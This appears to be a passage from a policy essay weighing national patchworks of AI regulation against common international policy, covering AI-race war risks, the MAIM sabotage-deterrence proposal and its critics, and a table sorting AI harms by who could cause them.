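Some people would do without a common policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's pledge to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In an August 2026 essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

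The case against a single policy is serious. Nobody knows yet which rules AI needs, so a worldwide rule could make a mistake hard to undo, whereas customers can quickly leave a company whose product fails. Courts can apply existing law, as they may in the class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. Engineers can use the best models to repair software, as Saxe recommends. Competition also keeps any one company from deciding alone what everyone may do with AI, which is one reason Altman and Brockman value it.

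Competition and existing law are often enough for ordinary products. In many countries, a bank that uses AI to refuse loans on racial grounds is already breaking the law, so no treaty is needed to forbid it. But competition does not protect people who never bought the product. Courts can act only once someone has a case to bring, and no developer could pay the damages for a pandemic.

Competition between states adds a risk of war, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this could happen. A government that fears a very fast attack may let AI decide when to launch its missiles, and the Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two rivals could both expect to win a war. A state might also attack first if it believed, even wrongly, that its rival's AI would soon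 be able to find its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear states' countermeasures, but leaders might still act on the fear that it could.

The paper acknowledges that advanced AI could also help to prevent wars, for instance by monitoring arms agreements. Governments would get that benefit only if they had agreements to monitor. The paper also finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to beat China might prompt it to start racing.

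The slogan that whoever wins AI wins everything also weakens the argument for competition. If the slogan is true, competition can keep power divided only until someone wins.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Other strategists think a state would never let its rival win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

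According to this argument, a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate or destroy the others. The other states could not trust its promises, and would also suffer if it lost control of the system. They would therefore threaten to disrupt the project, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. If every state expected this, none would try to gain sole control.

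Mutual assured destruction, which the name MAIM recalls, relies on a nuclear state's threat to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM a state would instead act before its rival finished, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. The clearest trigger would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

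Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the role-playing exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but both carried on. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide its survival may accept a delay and keep trying to build it.

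The trigger is also hard to detect. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists limited visibility and unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies who count chips and data centres might miss a better algorithm, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Such spies might also mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence.

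Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Spies notice 80 per cent of real breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 70 per cent of alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not close to a breakthrough. The spies would also miss a fifth of the real breakthroughs.

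Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without their strategy. This is true, but a plan that depends on sabotage gives governments more reason to act on a bad guess. They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that line. In most forecasts, they add, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

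The threat may also become more dangerous over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. But developers have good reasons to improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if they made their projects very resistant to covert sabotage, states would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

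Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that deterrence could lead to inspections, because a state that can punish cheating has less to fear from signing an agreement. MIRI objects that this is circular if a state needs inspections to know when to make its threat. It suggests making the threat apply much earlier, at advanced chip factories or very large data centres, which spies can see. Deterrence then begins to resemble the enforcement clause of a treaty. Deterrence would still do nothing about a criminal with a downloaded model, because there is no data centre to threaten.

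### Which harms depend on the least careful actor?

Whether a patchwork is good enough depends on how far a harm spreads, whether people can repair it and how many actors could cause it. Bostrom's categories help to sort the main cases:

| Harm | Who could cause it | Could a patchwork handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or unsafe medical software | A seller or user in the country concerned | Yes, because each country can protect its own residents |
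| Many small harms that add up, such as AI-written disinformation | Large numbers of people and companies | Largely, if the biggest markets act and a few offenders don't matter much |
| Cyberattacks | Any capable attacker, anywhere | Partly, because defenders can repair most systems |
| An engineered pandemic | One group with the skill, the materials and the motive | No, if any source of help or materials stays open |
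| War brought on by an AI race | A few powerful states | Only if those states agree |
| Loss of control of a superintelligence | Any developer able to build one | Only if it binds every such developer |
| A danger that even careful experts miss | Everyone who uses the technology | Sometimes better than one policy, if different methods reveal the flaw |

Many AI harms that people face in daily life belong in the first two rows. The European Union can ban a nudification app without China's agreement, for example, and other governments can copy the ban if it works.

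Cyberattacks fall in between. An attacker can work from a country with weak laws, but a hospital that installs security updates is safer wherever the attacker lives. One unprotected hospital does not usually endanger all the others, so each improvement helps even if some countries do nothing.

A pandemic is different because it crosses borders and its deaths are irreversible. Even if all careful developers refused to help a terrorist design a virus, one open-weight model with the same ability and no working safeguards would undo much of that effort. Governments could add protections elsewhere, such as requiring every company that sells DNA to screen its orders, but a single company that didn't would create a similar gap.

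The least careful developer can cause a loss of control only if it can build a dangerous system. Very few companies can afford frontier training today, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Strict, compatible rules in those two countries could therefore cover most of the danger for now, without a world regulator. As better algorithms make training cheaper, more companies and countries will be able to build such systems, and each will have to be just as careful.
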